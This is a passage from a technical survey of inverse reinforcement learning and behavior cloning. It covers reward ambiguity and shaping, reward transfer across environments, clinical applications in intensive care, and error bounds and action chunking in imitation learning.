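The network needed more demonstrations when it started from raw maps, and it could at best match its performance with ready-made features, because the true reward in these tests was built from those features. In another test, Wulfmeier and colleagues added colors that had no effect on the reward, and the network overfitted to them slightly more than a rival method did. This overfitting matters more when the reward has to work in a new setting. The algorithm still needed known transition probabilities and a full planning step in every round, and all the tests used toy grids.

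Video games were much harder. Tucker and colleagues worked from four screen frames at a time, or 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for the simulated Humanoid. They adapted AIRL, a variant of GAIL designed to keep a usable reward, and gave it eight demonstrations from an agent trained on the real score. In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, their best versions came close to the expert. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the basic version scored zero, like random play. The improved versions accelerated and stayed on the road but kept hitting other cars. They scored some points, while the expert scored over 400.

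The main difficulty was learning the reward rather than optimizing it, since reinforcement learning agents that received the real score already outperformed humans on 70 percent of Atari games. With small training sets, the classifier too often labeled new runs by the same expert as fake, which indicates that it had memorized details of the recordings. Training it on more of the learner's past behavior reduced this problem but did not remove it.

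Tucker and colleagues also tried to shrink the input with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. In Pong, standard designs often left out the ball, which covers only a few pixels but decides the game. Their design kept the ball, but an autoencoder has to rebuild the whole picture, so it also preserves many details irrelevant to the reward.

An engineer could argue that the old hand-designed features were useful. Tucker and colleagues point out that the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, plus the score, are enough to describe Pong. In Enduro, a feature for the distance to the next car might well have helped with the collisions. Without such features, a network has to learn from a few demonstrations what a person could have supplied in an afternoon.

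This reply is strongest when people know what matters, as they do in Pong, but what matters in terrain is less obvious. When Silver and colleagues gave LEARCH only five terrain classes defined by an expert, its error rose from 0.43 to 0.52 because the classes left out useful information. The 0.43 result also relied on engineered features.

Tucker and colleagues planned to keep working on stability. The following year, a different team's paper, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), cited the earlier Atari results as a case where IRL failed despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. The new method still learned a reward, but from demonstrations ranked from worse to better.

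### Intensive care, where the learner cannot practice

Hospitals have no accurate simulator of a critically ill patient and can't let an algorithm experiment on a real one, but they have plenty of recorded decisions. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) used the records of 707 admissions to study when clinicians take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. The researchers described each patient by 13 measurements, such as heart rate and age. Following earlier work and hospital guidelines, they wrote a reward with seven terms, including one for stable vital signs and a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, and used IRL only to find the seven weights.

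Abbeel and Ng's algorithm never converged on this task. Yu and colleagues blamed features based on the length of a patient's stay and the number of intubations. Both also depend on factors such as a shortage of ward space, so the features could not separate expert decisions from poor ones. This is much like the blood-pressure problem, but it occurred in real data.

Bayesian IRL converged, and its policy matched the clinicians' combined decisions 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent for a policy trained with equal weights on all seven terms. But the two sets of weights were very different. IRL gave a weight of 0.28 to extra hours on the ventilator and 0.02 to putting a patient on it, whereas equal weighting gives each about 0.14.

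Yu and colleagues interpret the learned weights as the doctors' priorities. Hand-made features make this possible, since a clinician can read seven weights and dispute any of them. The weights do matter, because three random sets matched only 14 to 24 percent of decisions. But the best set beat the second best by only 0.4 percentage points on these records, which is weak evidence for choosing one over the other. Agreement with clinicians also doesn't show that patients would do better.

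Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, looked for a way to do without the simulator. Their application was the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Abbeel and Ng's method needs the feature expectations of every candidate policy, which it normally gets by running the policy. Lee and colleagues instead train a network to estimate them from the fixed records, using the relation

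μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[μ(s′, a′)]

where φ(s, a) stands for the features now, μ(s, a) for their expected discounted total from now on, and a′ for the action the candidate policy would take in the next state s′. The estimate is reliable only while the candidate behaves much like the clinicians. If it chooses doses that nobody gave, the records contain nothing to correct the estimate.

Lee and colleagues therefore first train a network to predict both the clinician's action and the patient's next state. The network's policy becomes the starting point for IRL, and its hidden layers provide the features. IRL could run here only after a form of behavior cloning had supplied both. On three simple control tasks, the full method performed at least as well as the cloned policy and outperformed earlier IRL methods for fixed data.

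Yu, who was lead author on the ventilation study, changed method in a later paper on the same problem. In *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2020), Yu, Ren and Dong used a hand-written reward and added a penalty for departing from the clinicians' actions. They do not criticize IRL or explain why they left it out. The new policy matched 41.5 percent of sedative doses, compared with 54.2 percent for the IRL policy in 2019, although the two tests may not be comparable.

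Other researchers continued to use IRL in intensive care. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2022 literature review, found six papers on treatment decisions, two of which used IRL. In 2026, Benac and colleagues applied it to intensive-care records to understand past decisions, not to recommend new ones. For sepsis, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns its reward from comparisons between courses of treatment. This removes the need for near-optimal demonstrations, but the learner still cannot safely try new actions, so its policy depends heavily on whether the reward is right.

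## Does a recovered reward carry over to new situations?

The driver in the toll-road example took the free road on eight days out of ten, and maximum-entropy IRL gave the free road a reward 1.39 higher than the toll road's. Suppose the city is considering a new toll road that would charge the same toll but save 15 minutes instead of 5. A learned reward can predict how often this driver would pay the toll only if it weighs each minute of travel separately from the toll.

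Write t for the cost of a minute and c for the cost of the toll, both in units of reward. The free road takes five minutes longer, so the ten recorded days establish only that

c − 5t = 1.39

The values t = 0.1 and c = 1.89 fit the data perfectly, and so do t = 0.3 and c = 2.89. On the new road, the reward for paying exceeds the reward for the free road by 15t − c, which equals 10t − 1.39. If t is 0.1, the difference is −0.39, and the model predicts that the driver will pay on about 40 percent of days. If t is 0.3, it is 1.61, and the model predicts about 83 percent. Another thousand days of data from the same commute would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise but would not determine t.

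Economists ran into this problem when they tried to forecast the effects of new policies. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect it to Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of econometric models. Lucas argued that people change how they make decisions when policies change, so a model fitted to past decisions can give misleading forecasts. Predicting behavior in a changed environment requires knowing the specific reward people are pursuing, not just one that reproduces their past behavior.

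### Rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart

The toll-road weights are a small case of *reward ambiguity*, the fact that many different reward functions explain the same behavior equally well. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything gives every policy the same total, so the expert's policy is optimal, but so are all the others. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it doubles the total of every policy.

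Maximum-entropy IRL can rule out both, because it predicts how often the driver takes each road as well as which road is best. An all-zero reward would have the driver split the days evenly between the roads, and doubling the difference to 2.77 would put the driver on the free road 94 percent of the time. But this fixes the scale only if we already know how random the driver's choices are. If we assume they are twice as random, the same ten days imply a difference of 2.77.

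*Potential shaping* leaves even the frequencies unchanged. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Since the starting state doesn't depend on the policy, every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999.

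Shaping causes problems when the reward is used in a new situation. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads to a bridge, a right turn leads to a dead end, and crossing the bridge to the office earns 10. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 0. Shaping this reward with Φ = 10 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else changes the reward for the left turn to 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the reward for crossing the bridge to 10 − 10 = 0. The two turns are still worth 9 and 0, so an expert who turns left every day fits both versions of the reward.

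Then a road crew swaps the two roads. Under the original reward, turning right is now worth 9. But if an algorithm stored the shaped reward as a table of states and actions, the table still lists 9 for turning left at the junction, while turning right leads to a bridge crossing worth 0. A car trained on this table drives into the dead end. Recomputing the rewards with the shaping formula would avoid this error, because the formula uses the state the car actually reaches, while the table's values were computed from the old destinations.

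Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much one environment leaves open. They assume the maximum-entropy model of choice with a known degree of randomness λ, and suppose that we know the expert's policy π perfectly. Then we can pick *any* function v of the state, and exactly one reward makes π the best policy and v its value:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A grid with 100 cells and four moves per cell has 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per cell, or 300 in total, since the four must add up to 1. This leaves 100 numbers free, one for each cell. Cao and colleagues explain that the expert's choices depend on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of the state it leads to, and one environment is not enough to separate them.

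If v is zero, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which scores each action by how often the expert takes it. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information beyond the expert's policy, so recovering it amounts to behavior cloning.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, derived the same formula in a different way. For cases where the only information is demonstrations from one environment, they proposed averaging over all the rewards that fit, with weights that don't favor any policy in advance. In the maximum-entropy model, this average is log π(a|s), up to rescaling. When they tested their averages in a grid where the arrow actions were reversed, the resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions. A different weighting would give a different average, so this doesn't prove that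 imitation is the best possible approach. But it suggests that with one environment and no further assumptions, IRL has little advantage over imitation in a new setting.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another assumption is that the reward depends only on the state the agent is in, not on the action it takes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built AIRL, the variant of GAIL mentioned earlier, on this assumption in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the junction example, such a reward can assign a value to being at the office but not to turning left. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment links its states closely enough, the recovered reward equals the true one up to a constant.

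AIRL's classifier combines the policy's own probabilities with a score made of two learned functions:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping learned from the demonstrations. After training, the engineer discards h and keeps g as the reward.

Fu and colleagues first tested this with AIRL in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version, whose reward depends only on the state, recovered the true reward. The version that could also use actions recovered a shaped reward, and when they changed the transition probabilities, a policy trained on it did only slightly better than random choice. They then used a maze in which the route to the goal went around the left side of a wall during training and the right side afterwards. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently.

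In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of an Ant robot running normally, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The damaged Ant turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that did not appear in the demonstrations. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an Ant trained on the true reward. A policy that GAIL had trained on the healthy Ant scored −58.8 on the damaged one and failed to move it forward.

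This is good evidence that a reward can transfer something to a new situation that a policy can't. However, the GAIL policy had no training on the damaged body, while the reward methods trained a new policy on it from scratch. The advantage therefore requires a simulator of the new situation or a robot that can practice in it. The policy trained on the recovered reward also achieved only about 41 percent of the available score.

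The state-only restriction can also hurt performance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 without the restriction and 892 with it, while the expert scored 1,811. Many tasks penalize effort or fuel use, which depends on the action, and a reward based only on the state may be unable to express that penalty.

Later methods improved on the Ant result, though the table reporting the improvement is easy to misread. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ML-IRL, lists scores under "reward transfer" and "data transfer". Under "reward transfer", the algorithm learns a reward on the healthy Ant and reuses it on the disabled one. Under "data transfer", it learns the reward while practicing in the disabled Ant, using recordings of the healthy one, so the reward never moves from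 one environment to another.

ML-IRL scored 187.7 with reward transfer, about 59 percent of the 320.2 reached with the true reward. It scored higher, 221.5, with data transfer, which learns a fresh reward in the new body. f-IRL, a method that matches how often the expert visits each state, also did better with data transfer (188.9) than with reward transfer (156.5). IQ-Learn scored about zero with reward transfer, which fits the earlier point that its reward depends on the environment's dynamics.

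Zeng and colleagues list a reward transfer score of 130.3 for AIRL, the same figure that Fu and colleagues had published. They probably copied it, since they also write that AIRL performed poorly in their ordinary imitation tests despite much tuning. The two papers therefore shouldn't be counted as two independent successes for AIRL. Both also test the same pair of robot bodies, on a task where the true reward is for moving forward, which is unusually easy to express as a function of the state.

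### Rewards that fit only near the demonstrations

A reward can also fail when the physics stays the same and only the starting positions and goals change. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this case. In its simplest task, a point moves across a plane to a goal at the center, and the learner gets four demonstrations of five steps each. The natural reward rises steadily as the point gets closer to the goal. AIRL instead learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low everywhere else.

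They trace this to the maximum-entropy objective, which raises the reward along the expert's paths and lowers it along the learner's. That is enough to reproduce the expert, but it doesn't push the algorithm to learn useful differences in reward between places the expert never visited. Poor approximation was not the problem, since a version of maximum-entropy IRL that computed the sum over paths exactly also did much worse than their method.

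That method, BC-IRL, evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It updates the policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's in the recorded states, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Because the policy explores during training, the reward has to guide it from many states that aren't in the recordings. In the point task, BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward centered on the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained new policies from new starting positions, the average squared final distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, although the AIRL figure varied a lot between runs.

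But AIRL's reward was not exactly wrong, since it was still high at the center of the X, where all four paths reach the goal. With three times as much training, the policy found the center and finished at 0.08. The difficulty here was search, because a learner that starts far from the ridges gets no indication of which way to go.

In a larger test, Szot and colleagues used 100 demonstrations of a simulated seven-joint robot arm reaching for goals inside a cube 20 centimeters wide. They then drew goals from larger cubes. The table shows the percentage of successful reaches.

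| | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL, new policy trained on its reward | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| AIRL, new policy trained on its reward | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| BC-IRL, original policy | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| Behavior cloning | 86 | 56 | 35 |
| GAIL | 88 | 58 | 37 |

Even AIRL's overfitted reward did far better than cloning with the 40-centimeter cube, which has eight times the volume of the original, but it lost that advantage with the 55-centimeter cube. Unlike the cloned policy, the new policies had the benefit of practice in the new setting. But BC-IRL's lead over AIRL comes from a better reward, because AIRL's policies had the same practice and still reached only 34 percent on the hardest test.

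BC-IRL learned a much more useful reward than AIRL from the same demonstrations in the same environment, which weakens the case that transfer fails because of ambiguity alone. Some of the failures came from the training objective, and researchers could fix them without new data. However, both tasks were simple reaching problems and the dynamics never changed, so BC-IRL's results don't resolve the objection about shaping.

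### Experts in different environments

The toll-road ambiguity disappears if the new road opens and we watch the same driver for a while. If the driver pays on 83 percent of days, then 10t − 1.39 = 1.61, so t is 0.3 and c is 2.89. Recordings from a whole road network contain many such comparisons, because different trips trade time for money at different rates. This is one reason routing suits IRL. Google Maps later tested whether learned rewards generalize across regions.

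Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two experts pursue the same reward in environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, or with different discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the intuition: the reward stays ambiguous only if different shaping in each environment can produce the same shaped reward. In the junction example, a bonus for turning left could explain the expert's choice before the road crew arrives, but not the right turn afterwards.

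Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different" to identify the reward. They arrange the transition probabilities of both environments in one matrix and compute its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. With n states, the matrix has 2n columns, and the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In a grid of 100 cells, two environments passed this test when a random move replaced the chosen one 40 percent of the time in one and 20 percent in the other.

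Some parts of a reward cannot be identified however many experts we watch. Suppose the reward depends partly on the weather. No action changes the weather, so a driver who loves sunshine and one who hates it may behave identically. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward cannot be identified when any such outside variable is present. But a preference that never affects a choice in the old environments may not affect one in the new environment either. In a windy grid, the researchers could not identify the reward, but four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for any other pattern.

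Knowing which features the reward depends on also helps to identify it. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, behaviour in two environments was not enough to determine the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same two environments were enough to determine it exactly. The hand-made features of early IRL therefore saved computation and, if engineers chose the right ones, also made the reward less ambiguous, because each feature they left out was one less way for the reward to vary.

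All this assumes that we know each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the differences have to be large. For example, if the new toll road saves 6 minutes instead of 15, the model predicts that the driver will pay on 22 percent of days when t is 0.1 and on 25 percent when t is 0.3. The two roads still determine t in principle, but we would need several hundred commutes to tell these percentages apart.

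*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which a recovered reward transfers badly. There are two states, and the experts earn a reward for being in one of them. One expert acts in an environment where actions have no effect on the next state, and the other in an environment where they have almost none. The two environments together pass the rank test, yet a reward with its sign reversed, which favors the wrong state, fits one expert perfectly and the other almost perfectly. A policy trained on the reversed reward performs very poorly in another environment where actions do control the state.

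They replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of shaping terms that each leaves undetermined. If the environments differ enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts is guaranteed to transfer to any dynamics, with an error that shrinks as the fit improves. With a single expert, transfer is guaranteed only for small changes in the dynamics. By this standard, a reward learned in one environment is a poor candidate for transfer to an Ant with disabled legs, unless an assumption such as a state-only reward makes up for the missing data.

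### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If IRL needs varied environments, someone has to choose them. A laboratory can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, but each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose the environments. It first cycles through all the available ones to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations where the expert's behavior would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

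The largest shortfall across the available environments provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments to choose from affects only the length of the opening phase, not this rate. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce this term.

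In one experiment, each set contained 100 random mazes with the same three goals. A version of the algorithm without the opening phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal, an expert who wanders at random shows that no reachable cell is better than any other, which a solvable maze might not have revealed.

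Another experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best possible value, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the even sets, all the environments differed from each other by a similar amount, while the uneven sets mixed similar environments with unusual ones.

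| | Training environments | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking turns | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavior cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With one training environment, cloning beat IRL on both the even and uneven test sets, although only the IRL learner could compute a new policy for each test environment. With several training environments, IRL's shortfall on the even sets fell to about a sixth of its earlier size. Almost all of this improvement came from the variety of environments, since rotating through them did nearly as well as choosing them actively. On the uneven sets, rotation was barely better than cloning from one environment, and active choice accounted for most of the improvement.

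These results favor the view that transfer failed mostly because the data wasn't varied enough. Transfer fails in principle when an algorithm sees only one environment and may choose any reward, which is how researchers usually set up IRL experiments. In theory, transfer should work given enough variety, and it does in small worlds. But none of these studies showed this on a robot with an unrestricted reward. Villin and colleagues used small worlds with known transition probabilities and simulated experts that followed the maximum-entropy model exactly. People don't follow that model exactly, and varying the environments can't fully separate what they value from the mistakes they make.

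Varied data also helps methods that don't learn a reward for reuse. RIME, an imitation method, trains one policy on experts from several environments. On the even sets, its shortfall was 4.91, compared with 15.05 for cloning, and it computed nothing new for the test environments. On the uneven sets, it did worse than cloning. A team that can collect demonstrations under many conditions can therefore either fit a reward, which then needs a simulator or practice in every new setting, or train a policy directly on all the demonstrations.

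## Why did copying actions fail less than theory predicted?

Behavior cloning trains a network to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible:

minimize −Σ log π(a|s), summed over all recorded pairs of state s and action a

This quantity is the *log loss*. An action to which the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to it, and one given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Minimizing the log loss gives the network no information about what happens after a mistake, and for years this looked like a good reason to prefer inverse reinforcement learning.

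### The quadratic warning

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, explained why a cloned policy's errors compound. Supervised learning assumes that the test data resemble the training data, but this fails when a policy's own actions affect which states it sees next. If the policy errs at a rate of ε in the expert's states, its loss over a task of T steps can reach εT².

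In a 100-step task with one unit of reward per step, a clone that errs 0.1 percent of the time would lose 0.001 × 100, or 0.1 units, if each mistake lost one unit and had no further effect. The bound on its loss is 0.001 × 100², or 10 of the 100 units.

The two figures differ because of what happens after a mistake. Suppose that any wrong action puts a car in a ditch, where it earns nothing more. The clone then loses 4.9 units on average, and 18.8 if the task lasts 200 steps, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A car that could steer back onto the road within a step or two would lose very little. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the car never recovers, but researchers came to expect that case in general. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classical view that cloning does poorly on long tasks.

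Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes while control passes slowly from the expert to the learner. Its better-known successor, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), appeared in 2011. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as cloning repeated in a loop. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. After a few rounds, the data include the learner's typical mistakes. If the expert can always repair a mistake while losing at most u units, the loss is about uεT, or 0.2 units in the example when u = 2.

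DAgger needs no reward, so a remedy for compounding error that didn't require IRL existed from early on. But it requires letting a half-trained policy drive, and the expert has to spend time in every round judging the right steering angle without feeling the car respond. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how the expert's effort is measured. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) notes that if effort is measured by the number of trajectories, no method can improve on cloning in general. If it is measured by the number of states labeled, interactive labeling provably does better where mistakes are easy to correct.

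### Counting whole demonstrations

Cloning often did better than theory predicted, as Swamy and colleagues found with their walking robots. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra offered an explanation in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

The simplest example has a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same state, and a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Suppose one candidate departs from the expert at some point in 5 percent of episodes. The chance that it matches every action in 100 demonstrations is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. This chance is the same whether episodes last 100 steps or 10,000, because it depends only on how often the candidate matches the expert for a whole episode.

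With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, we can be 99 percent sure that any candidate matching all the demonstrations departs from the expert in at most 1.8 percent of episodes (ln(1,000,000/0.01)/1,000). Even if the clone drives into the ditch at the first step of every one of those episodes, it loses at most 1.8 percent of the available reward.

Leaving out constants, Foster, Block and Misra's bound for a deterministic expert is

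shortfall ≤ R · log|Π| / n

where R is the most reward an episode can pay, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. If rewards are dense, with up to one unit at every step, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. If the total is at most 1, as with a single point for a correct proof, the horizon drops out altogether.

This works for large networks because of the log loss. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the policy with the lowest total log loss makes the recorded episodes most probable. Foster, Block and Misra could therefore apply standard results on maximum likelihood to whole episodes. The older analysis started from an error rate per step and multiplied it by the horizon twice, once for the number of chances to err and once for the reward each error could lose.

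Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct. It limits how much worse than the demonstrator a policy with a given error rate can perform, whereas the newer bound also accounts for how low the error rate will be. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the task gets longer.

This depends on using one network for every step. If each step had its own rule, every extra step would multiply the number of candidate policies, so log|Π| would grow in proportion to T and the quadratic growth would return. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a proof that a shortfall of order T²/n is unavoidable when the policy is a plain table of states and actions.

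Foster, Block and Misra also ran experiments that varied the length of the task. Longer episodes did not widen the gap between the clone and the expert on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, or on the Atari game BeamRider. In another experiment, they trained transformers to write balanced strings of brackets, a stand-in for language, and took the results as support for the theory. But the robot and game experts were neural networks, which are easier to copy than human demonstrators because a similar network can match them almost perfectly.

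### Experts with memories and experts who slip

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that people steering a robot arm to open a drawer stop for several steps when the gripper reaches the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and only then pull. The camera image doesn't change during the pause. If people wait for ten steps, a clone that sees only the current image learns to pull with probability 1/11 at each step. It will pull within the first five steps 38 percent of the time, and about 6 percent of the time it will still be waiting after thirty.

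No policy of that kind can represent this expert, so the guarantee fails. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, calculated how large the error can then become. If the best available policy produces episodes at a squared distance of ε² from the expert's, training with the log loss can return a policy whose squared distance is of order ε²T, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, 0.001 can therefore become something like 0.1. The same factor of T applies to any objective that adds up losses step by step, including DAgger's. A different estimator avoids this factor in principle, but it is impractical to compute. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can come close to its accuracy, even for a simple family of models.

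Copying a stochastic expert, one who acts differently on different visits to the same state, takes more data than copying a deterministic one. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

Randomness in the expert's actions is a bigger problem when it consists of slips and the learner is supposed to do what the expert meant. Sriraman and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed can then grow as (1 − η)^−(T+2), where η is the chance of a slip at each step and T is the number of steps. With η at 5 percent, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. Only 0.6 percent of 100-step demonstrations contain no slip, so if a slip takes the expert off the right path permanently, very few demonstrations reach the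 end of that path. A learner that asks for labels as it goes can get further along the path each round, and the amount of expert data it needs grows only polynomially with T.

Experiments on language models tested this. In one task, a model learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher whose outputs were corrupted a fifth of the time. In another, it solved school math problems. Learning from the teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts did much better than cloning when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it was not. Copying a noisy expert along with its mistakes is not hard in this sense, so the result matters most when such a copy is not good enough.

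### When no action is ever exactly right

The counting argument works for actions that a clone can match exactly, such as "left" and "right", or words. But a robot's joint command is a real number. If the expert sends 0.500 and the clone sends 0.501, the clone counts as having departed from the expert at the first step of every episode, which makes the guarantee useless. For such actions, it is more useful to analyze whether the small difference shrinks or grows.

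Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which system it faces. Each expert's corrections stabilize its own system but destabilize the other. Taking no action would be safe in both systems, but the learner would not be imitating either expert.

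In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, but eventually every learned policy did worse than sending no commands. Simchowitz and colleagues designed this system to be hard, so the results are poor evidence about the typical robot.

The theorem applies to simple policies, those that react smoothly to the current state alone, however they are trained. This includes policies trained by IRL, unless the training also involves interacting with the environment. The result is stronger for unstable systems, where no algorithm, with any type of policy, can rule out exponential growth in error using only the expert's recordings.

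Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple way to get that spread. While the expert controls the robot, the system adds a small random push to each command but records the command the expert intended. The pushes knock the robot slightly off course, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. Some runs must be free of pushes, because otherwise the clone learns a path that has drifted away from the expert's.

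Unlike DAgger, this method takes a single round of data collection. On the simulated HalfCheetah, it did about as well as the iterative methods when the pushes were large enough. On the Humanoid, DAgger could do worse, partly because its poor early policies led it to states from which it learned little.

People can also demonstrate recoveries deliberately. *RaC* (2025) attributes failures on long tasks mostly to the data, since demonstrators usually record clean successes and a robot trained on them never sees how to recover when something goes wrong. It has people step in during the robot's attempts and show it how to recover and correct itself. These demonstrations supply the maneuvers that an IRL learner would have to find through practice, and training remains supervised learning.

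### Looking less often

Most large robot policies now also use *action chunking*. From one observation, the policy predicts the next several actions, then carries out some or all of them before observing again. Zhang and colleagues show why this can be safer than reacting at every step. In a stable system, an error fades while the policy isn't reacting to it, whereas a clone that reacts at every step can keep adding to it. With long enough chunks, the total deviation stays within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task runs. This guarantee requires the policy to carry out the chunk, so predicting ten actions and using only one isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues expect robot arms to qualify as stable when a low-level controller pulls the arm toward each commanded position, but they warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet".

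Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested that assumption by adding small errors to the actions of policies on twelve manipulation tasks. The error clearly shrank in few states, and in states with a measurable trend, it often grew. Chunking still works on tasks like these, so the stability argument can't be the whole explanation.

Lazzati and colleagues compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an image from several steps earlier. The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained on human demonstrations. Libero-90 and Libero-10 are suites of simulated tasks, and the other four are single tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

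| | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

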